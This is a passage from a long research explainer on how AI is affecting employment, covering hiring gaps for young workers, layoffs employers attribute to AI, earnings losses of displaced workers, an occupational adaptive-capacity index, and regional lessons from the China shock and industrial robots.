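Studies of AI and jobs seem to conflict largely because they cover different populations. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis by Atkinson and Yamco, divides occupations into thirds by exposure and follows 20- to 24-year-olds in the Current Population Survey. The share of these workers employed in the most exposed third fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. People of that age make up about 9% of the labor force, so even if every missing worker had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.08 percentage points (9% of 0.9).

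The Dallas economists also traced how people moved in and out of work, which a headcount doesn't show. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed, and young unemployed people who had last worked in exposed jobs found work at about the same rate as everyone else. But among young people entering the labor force, the share who found work in the most exposed occupations within a month has dropped by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. Unemployment rates by occupation don't show this drop because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so an unemployed computer science graduate who has only ever worked in a café counts as a café worker.

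Atkinson and Yamco checked earlier business cycles and concluded that the drop in entrants' success in finding work is not typical of downturns. Meng and Chen found gaps of similar size in the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, though they measured employment instead.

In *It's (Still) the Business Cycle*, Rodgers and Kassens (2026) of the St. Louis Fed argue for a cyclical explanation, describing a "low-hire, low-fire" economy that is especially hard on the young. Exposed jobs more often need a degree, so more of their workers first enter the labor market at 22 or later. If firms everywhere stop recruiting, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs will shrink fastest even if AI has no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where this reasoning should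 not apply. They also found that firms had cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than the group's normal turnover would explain. These findings weaken the cyclical explanation but don't rule it out, since a weak economy may hit the same occupations for reasons nobody has measured.

Smith cites a May 2026 New York Fed analysis of job postings for the view that it is too early to tell whether AI will add or remove jobs in the long run. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied postings and online professional profiles, and found that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and early-career hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result with payroll data, and they think the difference in data explains why.

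*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) is the best-known study to find no effect. It linked Danish surveys of chatbot use in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of them. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of exposure scores, because the surveys recorded who used the tools. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could finish long tasks by themselves. They also covered people who already had jobs, whose earnings could stay stable even if hiring slumped.

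*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, used records of actual Claude use to compare 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025. Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. Their employment result, which does not separate out young workers, agrees with the payroll finding for all ages. Their pay result is harder to reconcile with that finding. The largest declines were among the lowest earners, including 24.3% for service workers. If AI caused that drop, other pay data should also show it. Edlich and Slok present their estimates as causal, but the trends before ChatGPT make it doubtful that exposed and unexposed occupations would have moved together without AI.

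### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Employers' announcements seem to offer a more direct count. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tallies US employers' announced job cuts and the reasons given for them. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of these, or 28%, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the same report. From January to November they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, which is 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than a year earlier. Cuts blamed on AI have totaled 214,218 since Challenger began tracking the reason in 2023. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists arrive at a similar figure, 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026.

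Layoffs attributed to AI over three and a half years are few for a country of this size, equal to about one month of ordinary displacement. The government's survey of displaced workers found 7.4 million for 2023–25, or roughly 200,000 a month.

The monthly counts of job cuts that employers attribute to AI are also erratic. Employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large companies can easily cause such swings by announcing their plans, whereas machines replace workers more steadily. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. That month, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their most since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, led all states. If that plan explains most of the November jump, many of the jobs still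 exist, and some will be eliminated through retirement rather than layoffs.

A company also chooses which reason to give, and AI may sound better to investors than falling sales. Among IT companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, more than half of those that had reported third-quarter results mentioned AI and labor together on their earnings calls. A company may instead be cutting staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the tally, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

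However, the layoff counts miss firms that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, which is how the payroll and Dallas studies find that AI reduces employment. Goldman's separate model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, while layoffs attributed to AI have averaged about 5,000 a month since May 2023. The two figures cover different periods, and Goldman's depends on the model's assumptions, but the difference is what one would expect if AI reduces employment mostly through less hiring.

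One new development in the November figures is that consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, now cite AI as a reason for layoffs, according to Andy Challenger. He is quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a repost of a story from The Hill. Goldman also sees the effects spreading. In August its economists described them as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but by late October a Goldman memo included finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

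AI is also creating some work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above the industry's trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and laid-off graphic designers are unlikely to get them.

### Who has lost work, and what would show that AI caused it

The strongest evidence of job losses is for people in their early twenties trying to enter exposed occupations such as software development and customer service. These losses come mostly from employers not hiring them, and their size is uncertain because the gap in the national survey is much smaller than the one in the payroll records. The evidence is weaker for the next group, women without degrees in office and customer service jobs, because Pew's analysis cannot separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic or show whether the women were laid off or never hired.

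Experienced workers show no measurable loss as a group, though some have certainly lost jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and colleagues (2026), which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Layoffs could be rising among older graduates while young workers face a hiring gap. The layoffs may be more painful for the people involved, since Goldman found that AI layoffs hit workers aged 35 and older hardest (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

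Comparing exposed occupations with others is not enough to show that AI caused job losses. Comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't would be a stronger test, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not do this because ADP removes the firms' identities. Instead, they grouped states by how much people there use Claude, and found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the heaviest use. AI could produce that pattern, but so could a slump in technology hiring, since states with many technology firms probably use Claude more.

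Data on individual firms would also be hard to interpret, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A growing company may buy AI because it can't recruit fast enough, and a struggling one may buy it to cut staff. Either could make AI look responsible for a change in headcount that was coming anyway. Firms may also freeze hiring in anticipation of AI tools they have not yet bought, and an adopter may take customers from a rival that then lays people off. The cleanest test would need some firms to get access to AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. It would also need monthly records of workers' ages and occupations at every employer, which the United States does not have.

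The next recovery in hiring will be a rougher test. If the business cycle explains the young workers' gap, the gap should narrow when firms start recruiting again. If it stays open, or widens fastest in the occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, AI will be much harder to dismiss as a cause.

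## Estimating what displaced workers lose and who recovers

To forecast the harm from AI job losses, we need to estimate how much each displaced worker loses as well as how many jobs are lost. In studies of earlier layoffs, long-serving workers lost a lot, and most of the loss came after they had found new work. Estimates for other workers vary widely. The first figures for people displaced from AI-exposed jobs came out only in October 2026.

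### Why finding a new job doesn't end the loss

In the Pennsylvania records, Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced workers' earnings fell short of expected levels by about 40% of their 1979 pay in the first year after leaving and about 25% in the fifth. The shortfall stopped shrinking after the third year, and there was no evidence that earnings would ever catch up. From three years before the layoff to six years after it, the average worker lost about $50,000 in 1987 dollars. If the gap lasted until retirement at 65, the total would be about $80,000, more than three years' pay.

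Nearly everyone had steady work within 18 months, so unemployment explains at most a quarter of the $80,000 loss.

Jacobson and colleagues suggest several reasons why the new jobs paid less. Workers may have had skills that only their old firm valued. The old firm may have paid above the going rate, perhaps because of a union, or may have paid people less early in their careers in return for more later. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, tested whether losing a higher-paying employer explained the losses of people who lost jobs in Washington State in the Great Recession. About 70% of them moved to firms that paid at least as generously as the old one, yet their hourly wages still dropped and recovered slowly. Losing a higher-paying employer explained only 17% of the earnings losses. If the rest comes from losing a good fit with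 a particular employer, office workers are as exposed to that loss as steelworkers.

In Pennsylvania, losses varied more by industry and place than by age or sex:

| Group | Loss in the fifth year, as a share of 1979 earnings |
|---|---|
| Men | 26% |
| Women | 32% |
| Born in the 1930s | 26% |
| Born in the 1950s | 32% |
| Primary metals | 40% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 29% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 3.5% |
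| Laid off in Pittsburgh in 1982 (weak market) | 34% |
| Laid off in Philadelphia in 1985 (strong market) | 19% |
| Factory workers who found another factory job in the same industry | 17% |
| Factory workers who left manufacturing | 38% |

The figure for finance is the most relevant to AI because finance is the closest industry in the study to office work, though the figure comes from only 183 people. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that financial skills may transfer easily between firms, or that the industry may have been growing fast enough to absorb people who lost their jobs. If growth was the reason, workers could not count on the same result in an industry that AI was shrinking.

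Workers with as much seniority as those in the study made up only about 18% of displaced workers nationally in those years. Someone laid off after a year usually has less to lose, so applying the 25% to every predicted AI layoff would overstate the total loss.

### Low-wage and high-wage workers in the China shock

The Pennsylvania records did not include education or occupation. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) gives more detail on who lost most, using Social Security records on about 508,000 people with steady work histories. It measures each person's exposure to Chinese imports by how much those imports grew from 1991 to 2007 in the industry where the person worked in 1991. It uses the 1991 industry because people who switched later may have done so to escape the imports.

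They compared a manufacturing worker in a heavily exposed industry (the 75th percentile) with one in a lightly exposed industry (the 25th). Over 16 years, the worker in the heavily exposed industry earned less by a total of 46% of one year's pay. That averages about 3% a year, far below the Pennsylvania figure, because the comparison includes people who never lost their jobs.

Among workers exposed to Chinese import competition, those on low wages lost the most, while high earners' losses were modest. Exposed workers spent nearly as many years in work as others did but earned less per year worked. Low-wage workers mostly moved from one manufacturing industry to another, where they faced Chinese competition again. Across all exposed workers, the correlation between the import exposure of a worker's 1991 industry and that of their 2007 industry was 0.43. It would have been 0.17 if everyone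 who left had moved to work without import competition. High-wage workers changed employers with little loss and more often left manufacturing when they moved. The 2013 working paper of *Trade Adjustment*, by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, also found that high-wage workers were less likely to leave their first firm during a mass layoff.

Jacobson and colleagues had found fairly even losses across types of worker. A likely reason for the difference is that a mass layoff happens once, whereas Chinese imports grew for 16 years and kept hurting workers who stayed in similar work. AI looks more like the imports, because a secretary who loses her job and becomes a receptionist has moved to an occupation with almost the same exposure score.

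### Women and men who lose similar jobs

*The Gender Gap in Earnings Losses After Job Displacement* (Illing, Schmieder and Trenkle, 2024) followed 80,655 married Germans who lost jobs in mass layoffs between 2002 and 2012 and matched each to a similar worker who was not laid off. Over four years, men and women both lost about 25% of their previous earnings.

Before losing their jobs, though, the women had earned less, worked part-time more often and been in lower-paying industries, and people in such jobs usually lose less. When the researchers reweighted the women to resemble the men in jobs and work histories, the women's losses were about 35% larger than the men's. A summary from the German research institute IZA puts the average loss over five years at 35% of earnings for women and 26% for men.

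More women than men moved into part-time work, but that explains only part of the gap in losses between them. Five years later, full-time wages were about 7% lower for displaced men than for similar men who kept their jobs, and about 14% lower for women. The gap was much wider among parents of young children, because these fathers lost less than other men and these mothers lost more than other women. Displaced women were 11 percentage points less likely than men to look for full-time work, and mothers 27 points less likely. Displaced women also applied for lower-paid jobs. Preferences may explain some of this, as may the cost of child care and a husband's higher pay.

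The right figure for a forecast depends on the occupation. If AI displaces men and women who held much the same job, such as financial analysts, the women will probably lose more. If it displaces secretaries, most of whom are women, the unadjusted German result is the better guide. It shows women and men losing about the same share of their pay. German tax rules favor very small part-time jobs, so the gap between men and women in similar jobs may be narrower in the United States.

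### Older and younger workers

The Pennsylvania study found similar long-term losses at every age, but it left out anyone born before 1930 to avoid confusing layoffs with early retirement. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews research that includes older people, which mostly finds that they do worse. In one US study, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. In another, older workers lost more than twice as much in earnings as younger ones. Older people were also less likely to retrain, move or change occupation. The evidence on the young is less settled, and one recent study found that the youngest and the oldest lose most.

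Goldman Sachs economists estimated what workers lose when technology displaces them, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. Using surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations, they identified the occupations where technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980, then tracked people who lost jobs in them. In the ten years after losing their jobs, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many had moved into more routine jobs that required less analysis and less contact with people.

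Young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other displaced workers, because they switched occupations more readily and often moved into more skilled ones. Workers displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 still built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

### Telephone operators

Few of these studies follow women who lost office jobs to a machine that could do the whole job. The closest precedent is the telephone operator, who connected calls by hand. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied the years from 1920 to 1940, when AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network. Operating a switchboard was then one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T converted cities at different times, so the researchers could compare young women's work in cities that had and had not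 been converted.

Automation eliminated most of the operators' jobs, but young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as before, because secretarial work and lower-skilled service work, such as restaurant jobs, grew enough to employ them. Women who had already been operators were more likely ten years later than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

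US payroll data since 2022 show nearly the opposite pattern, with a hiring gap for young workers and no comparable gap for experienced ones. The telephone operators' case suggests that entrants can do well when one occupation closes if related occupations are growing. In the 1920s, a young woman who could no longer get a job as an operator could train for secretarial work. Secretarial jobs are now among the most exposed to AI, so today's entrants would need growth in other fields, such as health care.

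### Entrants who start in a bad year

New workers have no earlier earnings to measure a loss against, so economists compare people who left college in bad years for jobs with people who left in good ones. Kahn (2010), in *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy*, found that white men who graduated into high US unemployment still had lower earnings more than a decade later. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found milder losses among Canadian graduates. A typical recession cut their earnings by about 9% at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, and in total it came to a little under half a year's pay.

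The Canadian graduates recovered mainly by moving to better-paying employers, and the most advantaged did so fastest. Such moves depend on employers wanting people with a few years' experience and on graduates having been able to get that experience. If firms use AI for the work that beginners used to learn on, some graduates could miss that early experience and find it harder to move to better jobs later. The drop in hiring could also last longer than a recession, because an occupation that has stopped hiring beginners may never start again.

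On the other hand, a recession reduces hiring in almost every field at once, while AI has so far reduced it only in some. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's finding that students are increasingly choosing majors that lead to jobs less exposed to AI. A 9% initial loss that fades is therefore a reasonable central guess for a graduate who finds work in another field, but it is probably too low for one who spent four years training for an occupation that stops hiring.

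### Workers displaced in 2023–25

The latest US government survey of displaced workers shows that re-employment is steady and pay is worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in January 2026, 66.1% of people who had lost a job held for at least three years were working again, 18.3% were unemployed, and 15.7% were not looking for work. All three shares were close to those of two years earlier.

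Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, however, only 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. About 27% earned at least 20% less. These figures understate the loss as Jacobson and colleagues define it, because they leave out the raises people would have received in their old jobs.

Age made the largest difference. About 73% of long-tenured workers aged 25 to 54 had found work, compared with 57% of those aged 55 to 64 and 39% of those 65 and over. Many of the oldest group had left the labor force, some presumably to retire. About 68% of men and 64% of women had found work, a difference the Bureau treats as negligible, but 21.7% of the women were still looking for work, compared with 15.1% of the men.

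Goldman used the same survey, with earlier rounds, to compare people displaced from AI-exposed jobs with other displaced workers. Its sample covered more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. According to Lichtenberg, those displaced from exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing the job. Goldman calls these effects similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology. Those aged 35 and over took about five extra weeks to return to full-time work, and younger people took about three.

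These are the first direct figures on re-employment after losing an AI-exposed job, but they don't show that AI made the search longer. The survey doesn't record AI as a reason for job loss, and if hiring in technology and finance was slow for other reasons, people from exposed jobs would have taken longer to find work anyway. The one-year figure also probably depends on few people or on extrapolation, because the interviews took place in January 2026, about a year at most after any 2025 layoff.

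### An index of how well workers could cope

Exposure scores can't tell an analyst which of these losses a given worker is likely to face. Manning and Aguirre try to fill the gap with an index of adaptive capacity, which scores 356 occupations covering about 96% of the US workforce. It has four ingredients:

- Savings: the median worker's wealth, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses and subtracting unsecured debt.
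- Transferable skills: how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that have many jobs or that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow.
- Local job density: how many workers per square mile there are in the areas where people in the occupation live.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

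The ingredients come in different units, so Manning and Aguirre express each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for all workers. They average the four and rank occupations by the result. Suppose an occupation is 1.0 below average on savings, 0.5 below on skills and 0.3 below on density, and its share of older workers is 0.6 above average:

Average = (−1.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.6) ÷ 4 = −0.6

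If 20% of workers are in occupations with a lower average, this one scores 0.20.

Occupations more exposed to AI tend to have higher adaptive capacity, with a correlation of about 0.5 between the two. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity, such as web designers and marketing managers. The concern is for the 6.1 million workers who are in both the most exposed quarter and the quarter with the least capacity. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of them are women.

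The group consists of only ten occupations. The published employment figures for three of them (general office clerks, general secretaries and medical secretaries) add up to about 5 million of the 6.1 million workers. Women's share is so high because women hold most jobs of this kind.

The total also depends on the cutoff. Receptionists, with 965,000 workers, are excluded because they score 0.30, just above the cutoff of 0.25. Raising the cutoff to include them and the three other occupations that score about 0.30 would increase the total to roughly 7.4 million.

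Manning and Aguirre chose the four components of their index because earlier studies linked them to the cost of losing a job, but they weighted them equally for simplicity and did not fit the index to what happened to displaced workers. Savings belong in the index mostly because they help people pay their bills and take time to search. One study in their review found that severance worth two months' pay let people search longer but did not noticeably raise their next wage. The index also relies on occupational averages, which don't describe people who differ from the average, such as a clerk with a paid-off house and a pension or a marketing manager in debt.

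### What displacing a tenth of the group would mean

Suppose AI displaced 10% of the 6.1 million, or 610,000 people, and they found work at the rates in the government survey for long-tenured workers, 64% for women and 68% for men:

Women without work = 610,000 × 86% × 36% ≈ 189,000

Men without work = 610,000 × 14% × 32% ≈ 27,000

Total ≈ 216,000

By the survey's proportions, about 127,000 of the 610,000 displaced workers would be looking for work and 90,000 would have stopped looking. Most of the harm might fall on the other 394,000, who would be working again. If half of these took a pay cut, as in the survey, about two-thirds of all 610,000 would be out of work or earning less.

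The 10% is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. Goldman's forecast for the whole workforce is about 9%, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Goldman's April forecast was 6% to 7% over a decade.

The figure of 216,000 could be too low because the survey's rates are averages for everyone who lost a long-held job, whereas this group includes only occupations with low adaptive capacity, often because many of their workers are over 55. The survey found only 58% of displaced women aged 55 to 64 back in work. If people from AI-exposed jobs are also 10 percentage points less likely to have work, the total rises to about 277,000.

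The survey covers three years of layoffs, so many of the people in it had already had two years or more to find work, whereas a sudden wave of layoffs would leave more people recently out of work. Goldman also finds that firms have tended to concentrate automation layoffs in downturns, when jobs are hardest to find. Relative to other displaced workers, people displaced by technology took about three weeks longer to find work in past recessions than in better times.

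Manning and colleagues warn that most evidence behind their index comes from local layoffs, where similar jobs survived elsewhere. If hundreds of thousands of secretaries lost their jobs together, they would compete for the same openings as receptionists and payroll clerks, while AI was also reducing those openings.

The total could also be lower. The survey's rates are slightly better when they include people displaced from jobs of any length, which reduces the total to about 201,000. Some of the older workers would have retired anyway. Employers may also shrink their clerical staff by not replacing people who leave, which would displace fewer clerks but harm people trying to enter the occupation.

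### Whether educated workers will cope

The index implies that most exposed professionals would recover well from a layoff, and Goldman's historical results for college graduates support this. However, one study in Manning and Aguirre's own review found that displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost about 20% of their wages, while high school dropouts lost only 3%, perhaps because graduates had more training that was useful only to their old firm. A large Swedish study, by contrast, found smaller losses for the more educated.

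The published results of the 2026 survey break down re-employment by occupation but not by education. The table shows the share of displaced workers who had found a job by January 2026. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

| Occupation of the lost job | Held 3 years or more | Any length | Held under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and professional | 65.3% | 71.3% | 78% |
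| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 65.8% | 67% |
| Service | 65.2% | 66.7% | 67% |
| Production and transportation | 65.3% | 60.0% | 55% |

Professionals and managers did much better than office staff only if they had held the lost job for less than three years. Among long-serving workers the gap was 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a survey of this size. This fits the idea that experience at one firm produces skills that other firms don't pay for. It also fits Goldman's finding that workers with less time in the lost job recovered better.

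Professionals with savings can afford to wait for a better offer, so a low re-employment rate isn't always a bad sign. Pay after re-employment offers some support for this. Among long-tenured workers who found new full-time jobs, about 57% of those from professional and business services earned at least as much as before, compared with 44% of those from manufacturing. But 31% of the long-tenured workers displaced from professional and technical services were still unemployed, more than twice the share for manufacturing. Finance and insurance, whose displaced workers lost almost no earnings in 1980s Pennsylvania, now has one of the lower re-employment rates, at 58%. Some of these people may have lost their jobs only weeks before the survey, and the survey interviewed few of them because they number only a few hundred thousand nationally.

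The index's measure of transferable skills may also overstate how easily professionals can change jobs. It rates an accountant's skills as transferable because they resemble those of auditors and financial analysts, but it doesn't consider whether AI can do those jobs too. Its only allowance for the future is the government's employment projections. If AI improves at all of this work together, the occupations an accountant could most easily enter will be shrinking too. Low-wage factory workers had the same problem in the China shock, when their skills led them into other industries that Chinese imports were about to hit.

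## Predicting which regions will be hit

A displaced clerk's prospects depend partly on where she lives, because a town that has just lost many similar jobs has few openings left. A forecast of AI's damage therefore needs to estimate where jobs will be lost as well as how many. In the China shock, the best-documented test of whether laid-off workers move to places with more work, most stayed where they were. Economists who studied trade had thought location mattered little because they expected these workers to move, which would spread the losses thinly across the country.

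### Local jobs lost to Chinese imports

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) used the shift-share measure to compare commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. In zones whose industries competed with Chinese goods, imports raised unemployment and lowered labor force participation and wages. Benefit payments for unemployment, disability, retirement and health care also rose sharply there. The working-paper version (2012) attributed a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment over the same period to these imports, and called that estimate conservative.

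Chinese imports stopped gaining ground in the US market around 2010, but the exposed places had still not recovered by 2019, according to *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021). By the paper's midpoint estimate, imports cut the share of working-age adults in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, or 55% of the total decline. About 86% of the loss from imports became a fall in overall employment, because other industries hired few extra people. Income per person grew 1.8 points less in a heavily exposed zone (75th percentile) than in a lightly exposed one (25th). Government benefits replaced little of the lost income, and most of the extra money came through Social Security and Medicare, which people generally receive after they stop working.

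Some exposed places did much better than others. Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the 5% of zones that Chinese imports hit hardest. In 2000, 43% of Hickory's working-age adults had manufacturing jobs and 16% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh. Across the country, zones with few graduates lost more total employment than manufacturing employment, so other local businesses must have shrunk too. Zones with many graduates eventually had higher employment rates than they would have had without the imports, partly because people moved away.

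*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of who gained and lost. It uses employers' records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table shows what happened to a zone for each extra standard deviation of exposure, roughly the typical difference between a zone and the average. Job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

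| Relative change | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate, in percentage points | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The loss amounts to about one in seven manufacturing jobs. By 2019 the exposed zones had gained more than enough other jobs to make up for it, yet a smaller share of their adults had work. This can happen if the adult population grows faster than the number of jobs. Suppose a zone has 200,000 working-age adults, of whom 150,000 have jobs. If it gains 4,200 jobs and 8,000 adults relative to similar zones, its employment rate falls from 75% to 74%. The estimated fall in the employment rate is less certain for 2019 than for 2010, and chance could explain the 2019 estimate.

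Former factory workers accounted for less than 6% of the growth in other jobs. Young adults who had been under 18 in 2000, and immigrants starting their first US job, filled nearly all of the new jobs. These newcomers were more likely than existing workers to be women, Hispanic or college-educated. More than half of the gains were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops and restaurants. All the net growth was in industries that pay similar workers comparatively little.

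Manufacturing employment fell mostly because fewer young white men without degrees entered factories, not because existing workers left. US payroll data since 2022 show the same pattern in AI-exposed jobs, so in both cases a forecaster who counts only layoffs could miss most of a region's losses.

People in exposed zones also became less likely to take a job elsewhere. Autor and colleagues suggest that some workers could not afford to move or did not want to leave their families, that falling house prices made staying cheaper, and that the places where workers might have looked for jobs were often losing factories too. Fewer workers also moved in from other zones, which reduced local employment by about twice as much as the drop in workers leaving raised it.

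The 2021 and 2025 studies disagree about population. The 2021 study by Autor and colleagues found that exposed zones lost immigrants and adults aged 25 to 39, while the 2025 study found faster growth in the working-age population and more immigrant workers. The two use different data, control variables and years of import growth. Forecasts should probably not rely on either population result. Both studies support the weaker claim that too few people moved away to restore local employment rates.

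### Tax revenue, public services and robots

Local governments in the United States depend heavily on property and sales taxes, so a fall in house prices or spending soon reduces their revenue. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, found that zones exposed to Chinese imports had weaker house prices and tax revenue, and fewer public services, than other zones. Autor and colleagues add that poorer services may make a place less attractive to employers. A region can therefore keep declining after the original layoffs stop.

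Industrial robots are a closer precedent for AI than Chinese imports in one respect, since robots make the firms that buy them more productive. Chinese imports gave some American firms cheaper parts and equipment but hurt those that competed with them. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) used a shift-share measure to score US commuting zones by their industries' adoption of robots. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The most exposed zones showed no unusual trend before 1990, which makes an older decline a less likely explanation. Higher productivity at the firms that bought robots was evidently not enough to protect employment nearby.

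### Disputes over the size of the China shock

The shift-share method gives a sound answer if the growth of imports in each industry was unrelated to anything else that changed employment in that industry. It also gives a sound answer if each town's mix of industries was unrelated to anything else that changed employment there, but this is hard to believe, since furniture towns differ from university towns in many ways. Autor and colleagues rely on the first condition, because imports rose at different times and by different amounts in different industries. Checks against employment trends from before the shock mostly support that condition.

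A second criticism is that treating the 722 zones as independent makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Two furniture towns a thousand miles apart are both affected by any hidden trouble in the furniture industry, so they are not independent evidence. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2019) developed a correction for this, and Autor and colleagues report that their main conclusion about regional employment holds after applying it and similar refinements.

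The size of the effect has held up less well. *You Autor Know* (2025), a critique from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, first accepts the 2013 estimate and works out what it implies. It compares two hypothetical zones, each with 200,000 working-age adults and 20,000 manufacturing workers, one more exposed than 90% of zones and the other more exposed than only 10%. By 2007 the first would have about 2,700 fewer manufacturing jobs than the second, or 14 for every 1,000 adults. AEI considers this too small to explain a political backlash on its own.

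The critique then lists re-estimates, many of which are smaller than the original by half or more. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel improved the method, which cut the estimated effect on manufacturing by 55%. Jakubik and Stolzenburg also got a 55% reduction by counting only the value added in China, because some "Chinese" goods contain American parts. Bloom and colleagues got a 58% reduction by comparing only 1997 and 2007, two years with better data. If the effect were half the original estimate, the heavily exposed zone would still have lost about 1,350 jobs, or one for every 15 of its manufacturing workers.

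AEI also cites two studies that found gains outside manufacturing large enough to outweigh the factory losses. Autor and colleagues rejected this for the average zone in 2021, but in 2025 they found such gains, though only after 2010. The critics therefore have a good case that exposed places eventually regained jobs, but a weaker one that the workers recovered. The 2025 study found that people who had been in manufacturing in 2000 were less likely to have work in 2010, and that many later worked in lower-paying industries.

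National totals are the weakest part of the research. The 2013 study found that a zone with $1,000 more in Chinese imports per worker than another had a manufacturing employment rate about 0.6 points lower. Imports grew by $1,839 per worker nationally from 2000 to 2007, which implies a national loss of 1.1 points. AEI objects that scaling up a difference between zones ignores benefits that reached all of them, such as cheaper parts. The published totals are also easy to confuse. MIT's *Q&A* with Autor reports a loss of 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs overall by 2011, while AEI gives 2.35 million for manufacturing alone.

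AEI makes three other arguments against the national figures, and Autor and colleagues have at least a partial answer to each:

- Exports to China created jobs too. Between 2000 and 2012, however, manufacturing imports from China grew about four times as much as exports to China, and counting net imports instead gave similar local results.
- Vietnam and other countries would have filled the gap if China had not. Yet when China's share of the US market leveled off around 2010, the combined share of China and its Southeast Asian neighbors leveled off too. This says less about what would have happened if China had never opened its economy.
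- The share of adults in manufacturing fell at about the same rate from 1969 to 1999 (1.9% a year) as from 1999 to 2019 (2.0%). But a long, steady decline can still strike particular towns suddenly, and the later average combines a decade of surging imports with one in which they had leveled off.

A country can gain overall while particular places lose. Hanson, who wrote a 2021 paper with Autor and others, told the Brookings Institution that nothing in it disputes that free trade raises GDP. The paper finds that many zones ended up poorer, even with generous estimates of what shoppers saved. Bertrand (2021), in a published comment on the paper, likewise separates China's share of the national decline from the lasting harm to the most exposed communities. These studies are therefore a better guide to which places will fall behind than to how many jobs a country will lose.

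### The case that AI will do less local damage

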